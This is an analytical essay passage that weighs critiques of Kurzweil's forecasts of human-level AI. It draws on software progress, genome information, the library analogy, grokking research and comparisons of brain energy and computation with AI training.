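Kurzweil estimated that the productivity of software development doubles about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubles about every year. He offered this as a rebuttal because both are exponential. But over thirty years, productivity would rise 32-fold and computing per dollar about a billion-fold, and Lanier's complaint was about this gap. The estimate also measures how quickly programmers build things they already know how to build. Nobody knew how to build a mind, and working 32 times as fast may not help programmers solve a problem they do not understand.

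Lanier's evidence also has a weakness, because companies that sell office software have little reason to make it faster than customers require. Algorithms, the step-by-step methods inside programs, can improve a great deal where speed is the goal.

The example Kurzweil uses to show this comes from the German mathematician Martin Grötschel, and it appears in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), a rebuttal to a later pair of critics. Grötschel looked at a production-planning problem in linear programming, the branch of mathematics that finds the best plan (the cheapest factory schedule, say) when both the goal and the constraints are linear formulas. With the computers and algorithms of 1988, the problem would have taken 82 years to solve. By 2003 it took about a minute. That is a 43-million-fold improvement:

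43,000,000 ≈ 1,000 (faster processors) × 43,000 (better algorithms).

In fifteen years, the hardware doubled in speed about ten times, and the algorithms doubled in speed more than fifteen times. This refutes any general claim that software does not improve while chips do. Researchers have since made language models much more efficient to train, too.

It is less clear that Grötschel's example helps Kurzweil's forecast. It comes from a single benchmark problem, and the gain from a better algorithm depends heavily on the size and type of the problem. More importantly, mathematicians in 1988 could already state exactly what a solution to a linear program was and had a correct method for finding it, which they spent the next fifteen years making faster. Someone trying to write a program with general intelligence in 1988 had neither a method to speed up nor an agreed test of success. If better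 ideas contributed 43 times as much as faster chips, the example is also evidence against the strong claim that faster chips alone should be enough. It gives some support to the weaker claim, because it shows that researchers can sometimes find improvements as regularly as engineers do.

### Does anyone have to understand intelligence first?

The physicist David Deutsch thinks the missing ideas are different in kind from a faster algorithm. The blog post *Aeon Magazine* (2014) quotes him as writing that expecting to create AGI without understanding in detail how it works is like expecting skyscrapers to learn to fly if people build them tall enough.

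Deutsch has no doubt that AGI is possible. In an abridged essay on the Oxford Martin School's website (2012), he argues from the universality of computation, the principle that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical object, including a brain. He thinks people lack a theory of how minds create new explanations, which he believes they do by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and he considers the remaining problem philosophical. He wrote that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing would have been, despite sixty years of faster machines.

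The skyscraper comparison assumes part of what Deutsch needs to prove. Making a building taller doesn't help it fly, but giving a program more computation often improves its answers, as in chess. Evolution also produced human intelligence without understanding anything. In an online discussion of the essay, *David Deutsch on why we don’t have AGI yet*, one reader argued that a program could explain dark matter by generating random hypotheses and testing them against data, and that the only remaining problem was making this efficient. Another replied that nobody would take seriously a Go program that considered every possible sequence of moves. The second reader has the stronger argument, because efficiency is nearly the whole problem in an exponential search. But neither argument shows that the solution must come from philosophy rather than ordinary engineering.

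Deutsch has kept to his view. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, summarizing one of his talks, lists the point that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. The Decoder reports a test proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in which a future model called GPT-8 solves quantum gravity and explains why it picked that problem and how it found the solution. Nearly every human being would fail this test. Deutsch agreed that passing it would be convincing evidence of general intelligence.

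The computer scientist Drew McDermott discussed Kurzweil's 2005 book in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006). According to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, McDermott argued against a Singularity in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves. Goertzel found those arguments unconvincing in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). Self-improvement needs a first program to start from, as Lanier had pointed out. Kurzweil planned to get that program largely from the human brain, but he was vague about how models of several hundred brain regions would combine to form a mind.

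Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded institutes for brain science and AI, criticized this part of Kurzweil's plan with his colleague Mark Greaves in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). Wladawsky-Berger (2015) called their article the most thoughtful counter-argument he had seen. In AI Impacts' summary of the reasoning, human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves write that meeting Kurzweil's timeline would take a massive acceleration in the scientific understanding of the brain.

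Paul Allen and Mark Greaves doubt that faster hardware will lead to the software superintelligence needs, because of what they call the complexity brake. The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more they have to extend their theories. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes Allen and Greaves as saying that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among neurons, which makes the brain harder to understand. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* cites their point that nobody could simulate a bird's flight from an anatomical diagram alone.

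In his reply to Lanier, Kurzweil had already called this kind of doubt "engineer's pessimism". He recalled that in 1985 biochemists had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many of them dismissed the goal of finishing in fifteen years. They had failed to allow for exponential improvement in their tools. The example is a fair warning against judging a fast-moving field by its current pace, but progress in sequencing is unusually easy to measure because the genome has a known number of letters. Scientists can't say what fraction of the brain's workings they understand, because nobody knows how much there is to understand.

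Kurzweil's best evidence that modelling the whole brain was feasible came from work on hearing. The researcher Lloyd Watts had modelled more than a dozen brain regions that process sound. When he used his software as the first stage of a speech recogniser, it could pick out one speaker against background noise, which earlier systems had not managed. Kurzweil considered it conservative to expect detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, or by about 2031. The early stages of hearing were a favourable place to start, though, because researchers know exactly what sound goes in and have a good idea of what the first few regions do with it. They know much less about the inputs and outputs of regions involved in planning or abstract thought.

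Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argues that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand. He is right in principle, since a perfect copy works whether or not its maker knows why, but the roundworm's wiring map was not enough to produce a faithful simulation of the animal. A wiring map omits, among other things, how strong each connection is and how each cell responds. Deciding which of these details to measure requires some of the understanding that Cannon hopes to do without.

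The most capable AI systems since then have come from the third route, creating something from scratch. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, and building them did not require a detailed theory of the brain. Allen and Greaves were right that hardware would not be enough, but they overestimated how much the limits of brain science would hold AI back. In 2005 Kurzweil had likewise overestimated how much brain science would advance AI.

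### How much design does the genome contain?

Kurzweil's most interesting reply to the complexity brake is that the brain's design must be fairly simple because the genome is small. In his 2001 reply to Lanier, he says the human genome contains 800 million bytes, but only 23 million without redundancy, such as the ALU sequence, which occurs hundreds of thousands of times. He notes that this is smaller than Microsoft Word. He used the same argument against Allen and Greaves in 2011.

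The 23 million is debatable, since it keeps only about 3 per cent of the genome and biologists do not agree on how much of the rest matters. But the basic point survives even with the full 800 million bytes. Kurzweil gives the brain 100 trillion connections. To specify where one connection goes, a list would have to pick out one of 100 billion neurons, which takes about 37 bits. The whole list would need

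10^14 × 37 bits ≈ 4.6 × 10^14 bytes,

or more than half a million times the size of the genome. The genome therefore can't contain a wiring diagram. It has to contain rules that cells apply again and again, with a good deal of randomness at first, and experience then adjusts the connections. So much of the variation that Allen and Greaves find among neurons is probably not separate design that a programmer would have to copy piece by piece.

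Biologists, including the developmental biologist PZ Myers in a 2010 criticism of Kurzweil, object that a genome does nothing by itself. DNA specifies proteins and helps to control when cells make them. The proteins then fold, and cells divide, migrate and signal each other. A brain grows out of all this activity. The DNA does not describe the folding or the signalling. It relies on physics and on a living egg cell that already contains the machinery to read it.

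In computing terms, the length of a description depends on the machine that reads it. A few lines of code can draw a detailed picture if the computer already has a large graphics library, and the same few lines are useless without one. For a brain grown from a genome, the comparison is

length of a computer program for a brain ≤ length of the genome + length of a program that simulates a growing embryo.

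Kurzweil counts only the genome, not the embryo simulator that would have to run it. Nobody knows how long that simulator would have to be, but it might not be enormous, because the laws of chemistry are compact and the genome itself specifies most of the egg's proteins. But following an embryo molecule by molecule would take far more computing power than anyone has, so even a short program of this kind would be of no practical use. An engineer would want a program that does what the finished brain does without growing it first, and the genome does not show how long that program would be. Kurzweil answered Myers that he had used the genome only to set an upper limit on the brain's complexity and did not propose to work out the brain's design from it. This is fair, but it makes the argument much less useful for predicting when the software will arrive.

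A short program can also be extremely hard to find. There are 2^184,000,000 possible files of 23 million bytes, and each doubling of computer speed would let a brute-force search cover files only one bit longer in the same time. Evolution took billions of years to find the program in the genome. The blog post *The Singularity, AI and IEEE* (2008) describes computer scientist Eric Baum's view that evolution compressed a huge amount of information into brains and genes, and that AI researchers would somehow have to repeat the process. A crude estimate of the computation evolution used makes the prospects look poor, though probably worse than they are, because evolution selected for survival rather than intelligence and could not plan ahead. Researchers can aim directly at what they want. How much computation this saves depends on how good their ideas are, which Kurzweil's argument from the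 genome was supposed to make less important.

Deutsch makes a very similar argument, although he disagrees with Kurzweil about almost everything else. He writes that humans can create new explanations and apes cannot, so the information for this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He infers that researchers might be only one idea away from AGI, though that idea would have to be "one of the best ideas ever".

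Readers in the online discussion found several gaps in this argument. A mother's body might influence how genes act in the developing brain, and culture might supply some of what makes human thinking special. One also pointed out that if intelligence needs four ingredients and chimpanzees already have three, the fourth will appear as a small difference in DNA but won't work without the others. The difference in DNA measures how far humans are from chimpanzees, and nobody had built a machine with the abilities of a chimpanzee.

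## The comparison between adding compute and enlarging a library

One informal objection to Kurzweil's forecast compares a computer to a library. Written out as an argument, it has three steps.

1. A larger library holds more books, but it does not understand any of them.
2. A larger computer holds and processes more data, and it gains no more understanding than the library does.
3. So making a computer larger does not make it more intelligent.

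If "understanding" means conscious understanding, the library comparison repeats Searle's argument, and Kurzweil's dates could still be right. The comparison counts against his forecast only if it is about ability, meaning that extra capacity would let a computer store more answers but wouldn't help it work out new ones.

The engineer Robert J. Marks makes the same point in *AI Just Needs a Bigger Truck!* A man buys tomatoes at two dollars a pound and sells them at market for one dollar, and his accountant tells him to buy a bigger truck, which would only increase his losses. Marks adds that, in principle, Alan Turing's theoretical machine of the 1930s could have done anything that today's computers do. This is true only if Turing's machine has unlimited time. The principle doesn't distinguish between a calculation that takes a second and one that takes a billion years, so it can't show what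 extra speed is worth in practice.

Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023) makes the comparison with textbooks. A physics student who reached the frontier of her field after 20 textbooks would not become superhuman by reading 200, because the other 180 would mostly repeat what she already knows. The essay predicts that AI will level off around human level on many tasks for the same reason. But this argument is about data, not compute. A student can also get further by working longer on the same 20 books, and the arithmetic experiments described below show something similar in neural networks.

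### Language models as library catalogues

The psychologist Alison Gopnik applies the comparison to language models. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues group these models with writing, print, library catalogues and the Web, as tools that let people use what others have already worked out. They argue that an intelligent agent perceives a changing world, builds and revises models of it, and forms new goals. A language model estimates which words are likely to come next and generates text accordingly. They deny that "scaling", or giving current designs more data and computing power, will turn a language model into an intelligent agent.

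Farrell and colleagues think artificial agents are possible in principle, though they considered all existing systems very far from doing what brains do. They also think a language model does more than a catalogue, because it can reorganise the material it summarises. They compare this to the way market prices compress a great deal of scattered information into a few usable numbers. In a later essay, *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Cosma Shalizi keep both comparisons, grouping libraries with languages and markets with bureaucracies.

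Shalizi is blunter in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), which he wrote alone. He says that worrying about language models becoming uncontrollable AGI makes about as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues going feral. He borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to individuals, and intellect, which is what they leave behind for others to use. Barzun's example is the alphabet, which millions of people have learned but could never have invented. Shalizi thinks language models supply stored intellect but no intelligence.

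But Shalizi's technical description of the models makes them look less like catalogues. A model treats similar passages as similar, which he calls smoothing, so it can reply sensibly to a prompt that isn't in its training text, whereas a card catalogue lists only books that already exist. He replies that the model is still only reproducing the statistical pattern of the text, not reasoning.

This is the weak point in his argument, because the goal of training does not determine which method a program uses to reach it. A program trained to predict the next number in a text of correct sums can do so by remembering the sums or by adding. Researchers have to look inside the program to find out which it does.

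Critics made similar claims years before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. Mind Matters (2019) reports that the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, replying to a talk in which Kurzweil described computers reading 100 million sentences, objected that they "actually only retrieve words". In *The Singularity*, a 2015 contribution to Edge, the philosopher Daniel Dennett warned that people always tend to credit machines with more understanding than the machines have. His warning is a good reason not to judge a machine's understanding by fluent answers alone.

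### Storage, speed and procedure

The library comparison fails to distinguish between a computer's storage, its processing speed, and the procedure that uses both.

Suppose a computer has to add any two numbers of up to ten digits. It could store all the answers in a table. There are 10^10 possibilities for each number, so the table needs

10^10 × 10^10 = 10^20 entries.

Each answer takes about 34 bits, so the whole table would fill about 430 million terabytes. The method children learn at school requires only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying, and it produces any of the 10^20 answers in ten steps. Adding an eleventh digit to each number makes the table a hundred times as large but adds only one step to the school method.

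More storage lets the computer hold more of the table, and more speed lets it find an entry sooner, but neither helps with a sum that is missing from the table. So the library comparison holds for any computer that only looks things up by a fixed procedure. It also holds for hardware that nobody has programmed for the task, such as the supercomputers that had more capacity than a brain but were still used to simulate the weather.

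Jorge Luis Borges imagined the extreme case of a large library in his 1941 story "The Library of Babel." The library holds every possible book of 410 pages, with 40 lines to a page, 80 characters to a line and an alphabet of 25 symbols. That makes 25^1,312,000 books, a number with more than 1.8 million digits. They include a correct proof of every theorem that has a proof short enough to fit, along with countless proofs that contain a mistake. To pick out one book, a reader has to specify all 1,312,000 of its characters, which is the same as writing it. Having every book is therefore no use to a reader who has no way to find the good ones.

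In *Monstret i Turings bibliotek*, the computer scientist Husfeldt (2015) replaces the library's books with computer programs. He accepts that a superintelligent program exists somewhere in this "Library of Turing", and that a search for it need not try every program, since evolution found the human brain through a series of small improvements. But in 2015 he doubted that machine learning was on such a path to superintelligence.

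Training a neural network is a search by small improvements. The training program starts with random connection strengths, measures the network's errors on some examples, changes every connection slightly to reduce those errors, and repeats this many thousands of times. It tries only a tiny fraction of the possible networks. More computing power allows more rounds of adjustment, and each round changes how the network turns a question into an answer, which adding books to a library does not do.

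### Networks that memorise first and compute later

A network could use all those adjustments just to build a better lookup table. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) tested this on tables small enough to control completely. It used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In arithmetic modulo 97, the only numbers are 0 to 96.

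In their best-known experiment, they trained a small network on half of the table for division modulo 97, which has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, and tested it on the other half. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. A network that had only stored the training half would score no better than chance on the rest.

For a long time the network did just that. It got nearly all the training entries right in under 1,000 steps of adjustment, but showed very little sign of progress on the unseen entries until about 100,000 steps. By about a million steps it got nearly all of those right too. The data and the size of the network had stayed the same, and only the amount of computation had grown. Power and colleagues called this delayed success "grokking".

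They also measured how much computation can make up for missing data. On another operation, with 25 to 30 per cent of the table available for training, taking away a further 1 per cent raised the median time to success by 40 to 50 per cent. The argument about 20 textbooks overlooks that computation can replace some data, although the amount needed soon becomes large. With larger shares of the data, networks generalise without a long period of memorising first, which is why *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained them on only 1,882 of the 9,409 sums modulo 97.

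A high score on unseen entries shows that the network has something better than a list, but not what it has. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the method that small networks learn for modular addition. It turns addition into rotation:

1. The network places the numbers around a circle, so that each number becomes an angle.
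2. It combines the two angles with the identities of school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. It scores every possible answer by how well its angle matches the total, and picks the best.

On a twelve-hour dial, 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2. For addition modulo p, the score of a candidate answer c has the form

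score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / p),

where the sum runs over a few whole numbers k. Each k arranges the numbers around the circle in a different order. Every term reaches its maximum when c is the correct answer, while a wrong answer may do well on one arrangement but not on all of them. The networks that Nanda and colleagues studied used three to eight such arrangements, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

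Nanda and colleagues confirmed the method by disabling parts of it and watching the effect. They also found that the network first memorised answers, then gradually built the rotation method alongside them, and finally discarded the memorised answers. The score on unseen entries jumped late because the memorised answers had been interfering.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained on modular multiplication learn a related shortcut: they convert it to addition through logarithms, much as a slide rule does. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3^2 and 6 is 3^3, so their product is 3^5, which leaves a remainder of 5. Earlier researchers had analysed the numbers in an order that suits addition, so they thought the networks used a much messier method.

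These results refute the second step of the library argument as a general rule, because computation used for training did enable the network to answer new questions. But this ability is very narrow. A network with 97 symbols for numbers cannot even represent sums modulo 101. Each table also follows one exact rule, unlike most of what people write.

Researchers have only recently begun to look for similar delays in language models. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) traces delayed learning of grammar across versions of a model saved during ordinary training. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that when the field runs short of new text, longer training might help by taking models from memorisation to "understanding". This is still largely unproven for large models.

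### How much do larger networks memorise?

Larger language models store more, as the library comparison implies. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that larger models, when prompted with passages from their training text, more often continued them word for word. Models also repeated a passage more often if it had appeared many times in training. The link between size and stored facts is close enough that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's size from the number of facts it has stored.

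Morris and colleagues measured the limit in *How much can language models memorize?*, first released in 2025. They separated what a model retains about its particular training examples from what it has learned about the process that produced them. To measure storage alone, they removed anything general that a model could learn. They estimate that GPT-type models hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, such as connection strengths. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters can store 450 megabytes, or about 590 of Borges's books of random letters.

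Other methods give lower figures for how much a model can store. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites experiments in which models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. So, unlike the capacity of a library, the amount a network stores depends on how much computation goes into training it.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on larger and larger sets of text. The models memorised examples until they ran out of capacity, then retained less about each one and began to generalise. A shortage of space could have this effect because a rule that covers a thousand cases takes up less room than a thousand separate answers. On this account, enlarging a network without adding data makes such rules less necessary and helps only with storage.

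Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested networks on modular division and found that they can generalise without running out of space to memorise. Their networks stored about 0.785 bits per parameter. For arithmetic modulo 113, the half of the table used for training contains about 43,000 bits, so memorising it should take about 55,000 parameters. Networks slightly smaller than that still learned to solve the whole table. Somewhat larger networks generalised at once, although they had room to memorise the training half. Networks consistently memorised first and generalised later only when they were well above that size. The original network of Power and colleagues, with about 400,000 parameters, had roughly ten times the space it needed by the same measure.

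Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising and finding the rule. They timed memorisation separately by giving networks random answers, which have no rule to find. If f is the share of a network's capacity that the data would fill, the number of passes through the data it needs to memorise them is roughly

T ≈ 12 × e^(11.1f).

This gives about 3,100 passes when the data would fill half the network, and 37 when they would fill a tenth. Larger networks also find the rule faster, but the gain is much smaller, so beyond a certain size they memorise the data before they find the rule. For the largest tables tested, modulo 197 and 199, no size of network memorised first in all ten runs.

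This gives the library comparison some support, since extra capacity can make memorising easier than learning the rule. But the large networks still learned the rule when training continued. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) covers 384 combinations of settings and reports that doubling a network's width made it generalise only about 1.2 times as fast, while doubling the data made it generalise about four times as fast. Both studies used tiny networks on artificial tasks, so their numbers do not apply to language models. They do show that "more compute" is too vague, because a larger network, more data and longer training have quite different effects.

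### Who designed the learning method?

Defenders of the library comparison can answer that computing power alone didn't produce any of this, because someone had to design the learning method. Kurzweil claimed that AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, had needed no instructions to beat people. According to Mind Matters, the computer scientist George Montañez replied that "a human must define the incentive structure" and also build in the assumptions.

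The arithmetic experiments support his view. Power and colleagues found that steadily shrinking connection strengths towards zero during training more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most other changes to the training rule. The network also generalised only when the size of each adjustment lay within a range of about a factor of ten. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) redesigns the network to reduce its freedom to memorise, and reports faster learning. Better design can therefore greatly reduce the computation needed.

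This answer refutes the strong claim, but it requires dropping much of the original comparison. The designers of the training method did not program the rotation trick, and Nanda and colleagues had to discover it afterwards by analyzing the trained network. Networks trained with the same general method also learned subtraction, division and how to combine rearrangements of five objects, without anyone writing a procedure for each. With a learning method, computers can do part of the work that Kurzweil had expected brain researchers to do, which makes his weaker claim easier to believe than it was when people had to write every procedure themselves.

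How much extra computing helps a neural network learn a rule, rather than just memorise examples, depends on the problem. Power and colleagues trained a network on the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97. A person can write that rule in one line, but even with 95 per cent of the table of answers to learn from, the network only memorised its examples within the computing budget they allowed.

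## How much energy, computation and data the brain needs

Many critics of Kurzweil conclude that AI relies on brute force where the brain uses efficient methods, so more computing power only extends the wrong approach. For example, a small neural network can take a million rounds of adjustment to learn one table of arithmetic, while a child learns to add, speak, recognise faces and climb stairs with a brain that uses less power than a laptop.

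In *Intelligence is not Artificial*, Scaruffi (2018) estimates that AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, drew 440,000 watts for its 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. A human brain uses 20 watts, and a person can also cook a meal and drive a car with it. Scaruffi suggests a match in which both players get 20 watts. He argues that if one skill takes 440,000 watts, all of a person's skills together might take more power than all nations now use.

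Scaruffi's extrapolation assumes that each new skill requires another machine and that the machines stay as wasteful as the first one. Neither assumption has held up. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four specialised chips and beat the 2016 version 100 games to none, and one language model can now handle a wide variety of tasks. But Scaruffi is right that there is a gap between machines and the brain, though its size depends greatly on whether one measures energy, computation or data.

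### How the brain gets by on 20 watts

Most estimates of the brain's power consumption fall between 12 and 20 watts. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 watts and notes that the largest supercomputer draws more than a million times as much. The brain uses so little partly because most of its neurons are not firing at any given moment.

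Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, worked out how many neurons the brain can afford to use at once. He started from the sugar that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, burns each minute, and converted it into molecules of ATP, the fuel that cells run on. Most of the ATP keeps the cells alive and electrically ready to fire. About 13 per cent is left for pumping charged atoms back across the cell membranes after spikes, which takes 2.2 billion ATP molecules for each spike. The cortex has about 19 billion neurons, so the average rate is

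If spikes use 6.5 × 10^18 ATP molecules per second in total, and each spike uses 2.2 × 10^9, then 1.9 × 10^10 neurons fire an average of about 0.16 times per second each.

A neuron sending a strong signal fires about 50 times a second. At that rate, the energy supply can support one neuron in 312, and only if all the others stay silent.

*Synaptic E-I Balance Underlies Efficient Neural Coding* rejects Lennie's estimate because he used the energy of spikes in cold-blooded animals, and spikes in warm-blooded animals take less energy. This correction can't change the result much, because in Lennie's breakdown, sending the spike along the cell accounts for less than half of the energy used to pump ions. The rest is due to the currents the spike sets off at other cells' synapses. Even if sending the spike took no energy, the average spike rate would not double. A larger revision comes from *Exploiting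 neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* (2025), which gives an average of about one spike a second and attributes more than half of the brain's energy to spikes. Even with these figures, only one neuron in 50 could send a strong signal at once.

The brain uses almost as much energy at rest as it does when concentrating. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think* (2025), a review of brain-imaging studies found that a brain busy with a task uses only 5 per cent more energy than one at rest.

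Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, found that neurons use far more energy to send signals to each other than to combine the signals they receive. They estimated that combining signals takes only a fraction of a watt across the cortex, and that it yields about 10^8 times fewer bits per joule than physics allows. The brain is therefore energy-efficient compared with present computers but far from the physical limit, so engineers could in principle do better.

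Computer chips also use far more energy to move data than to compute with it. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) cites figures of about 20 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) for adding two 32-bit numbers and about 64,000 times as much for fetching them from memory. According to *Beyond scaling* (2026), communication grows faster than computation as brains and computers get larger. A standard language model compares every piece of a text with every other piece, so a text twice as long requires four times as many comparisons. Engineers have started to use some of the brain's remedies. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, only part of the network is active for any given word, much as only a few of the brain's neurons fire at once.

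### Would superintelligence need more power than a country has?

In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan (2023) use the brain's efficiency to argue that present computer chips cannot produce superintelligence. They calculate in four steps how much power superintelligence would take.

1. The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in great biological detail, needed 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons.
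2. A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, so a simulation of one would need 2.7 gigawatts. Stiefel and Coggan conclude that the real brain, at 12 watts, is about 9 × 10^8 times as efficient.
3. The computer took more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity. To correct for this, they multiply by another 30,000 and get 2.7 × 10^13.
4. They assume that a superintelligence would have to outperform all eight billion people together, and by a factor of three, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

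They combine these numbers in what they call the Erasi equation:

E(superintelligence) = E(brain) × f × G × s,

where f is the brain's advantage in efficiency, G the number of people to outperform and s the margin. The result is 7.8 × 10^24 watts, which is trillions of times the generating capacity of the United States (1.2 × 10^12 watts). If the machine has to outperform only one person, the result is 9.7 × 10^14 watts, still about 800 times that capacity.

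The second step contains a mistake, since 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is 2.25 × 10^8, a quarter of the figure they print. An error of a factor of four hardly matters in numbers this large, but it does matter when combined with a later concession. They allow that a machine could imitate what the brain does without copying its biology, and that this might save a factor of 1,000. They say this would not solve the problem, but for a machine that has to outperform one person, it brings the total down to 2.4 × 10^11 watts. That is about a fifth of American capacity, so the country could supply it, although it would be absurdly expensive.

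The larger weakness is the assumption that an intelligent machine has to do as much computation as a detailed simulation of a brain. Stiefel and Coggan compare thinking to pulling a cart, where a car and an ox must do the same work to move it the same distance. But getting an answer doesn't take a fixed amount of computation. Pruning, for example, lets a chess program choose the same move with far less. A person uses a whole brain to multiply two ten-digit numbers, so on this assumption and the Blue Brain figures, a machine would need gigawatts for the same calculation, yet a pocket calculator can do it with far less than a watt.

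Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection by excluding success in limited domains and writing that clever algorithms are neither robust nor flexible enough to count as truly intelligent. This might have been a reasonable opinion about the software of 2023, but they offer no evidence that it must be true of all software. Their argument also depends mostly on this opinion, though they present it as a matter of thermodynamics.

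Energy estimates depend heavily on the simulation's level of detail. In another simulation, IBM modeled a billion neurons, about as many as in a cat's cortex, using much simpler cells. *AHaH Computing* (2014) scales this up and finds that a human-sized cortex running in real time would need a little over 7 gigawatts. Stiefel and Coggan's figure for one brain in real time, with the division corrected, is more than 10,000 times higher. Neither simulation did anything intelligent, so neither shows how much detail intelligence requires.

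Their own paper contains the numbers for a different estimate. The supercomputer Frontier uses 21 megawatts to perform 1.685 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 8 × 10^10 FLOP for each joule. If Carlsmith is right that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to do what the brain does, a machine as efficient as Frontier would need

10^15 / (8 × 10^10) ≈ 12,500 watts.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip on sale since 2022, performs about 10^15 low-precision operations a second using 700 watts. The table shows the Erasi equation applied to each of these starting points.

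| How one brain is matched | Three times one brain | Three times all of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed simulation, as published | 9.7 × 10^14 W (800 times US capacity) | 7.8 × 10^24 W |
| The same, with the division corrected | 2.4 × 10^14 W (200 times) | 1.9 × 10^24 W |
| The same, with the thousandfold saving | 2.4 × 10^11 W (one fifth) | 1.9 × 10^21 W |
| 10^15 FLOP/s on Frontier | 37,000 W | 3 × 10^14 W (250 times) |
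| 10^15 FLOP/s on H100 chips | 2,100 W | 1.7 × 10^13 W (14 times) |

The last two rows assume that someone has written the right program, so they can't be used to predict when superintelligence will arrive. On those figures, electricity is hardly an obstacle to running one very capable machine, but it severely limits how many could run at once. There would not be enough electricity to run eight billion artificial workers on today's chips, while 10 million, at 700 watts each, would need 7 gigawatts.

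Chiel and colleagues, including Coggan, repeated the Erasi result in 2026. They drew the more modest lesson that AI companies should fund research into how brains save energy.

### Energy for training and for answering

A fairer comparison starts with what AI systems actually consume. A brain that runs on 20 watts for 20 years uses

20 W × 20 years × 8,766 hours per year ≈ 3.5 megawatt-hours.

A brain can't run without a body, and the whole body uses about 100 watts, so one could also count the 17.5 megawatt-hours of food energy it takes to raise a person to age 20.

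*Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023) puts the energy used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at more than 1,000 megawatt-hours. Nearly 300 human brains use that much in their first 20 years. Newer models need far more. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took roughly 300,000 megawatt-hours, about the amount 85,000 brains use over the same period.

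But a company trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its hardware allows, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning. The energy used to train Grok 4, divided among 100 million users, comes to 3 kilowatt-hours each, which a brain uses in about six days.

Ernst (2022) argued in *The AI trilemma* that replacing human thought with machine intelligence often makes decisions less energy-efficient. This is no longer obvious for single answers. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text question to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds, so a person who takes ten minutes to write an equally good answer uses more energy than the machine. But the brain uses most of that energy anyway, and concentration adds only 5 per cent, or about one watt. If one counts only this extra energy, the person can work for 14 minutes before using more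 than the machine.

Google's figure is for an ordinary question, and systems that reason at length or work on a task for hours use much more energy for each result. Still, the brain's large energy advantage is in learning, and Scaruffi's ratio of 20,000 to 1 for AlphaGo doesn't describe everyday use of a language model.

### A lifetime of computation

For computation, the brain's advantage is much less certain. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, then in a billion seconds, or about 32 years, it performs

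10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. That is 20 times as much computation as the brain does in its first 32 years. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the brain's total over those years.

These ratios depend on the estimate of the brain's computation. Carlsmith's range runs from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, so the computation in 32 years of life could be between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. At the bottom of the range, training GPT-4 took as much computation as 2,000 such lifetimes. At the top, it took a fifth as much as one lifetime, so the brain would have used more computation than GPT-4. Training Grok 4 took more than even the highest lifetime figure, but only by a factor of five.

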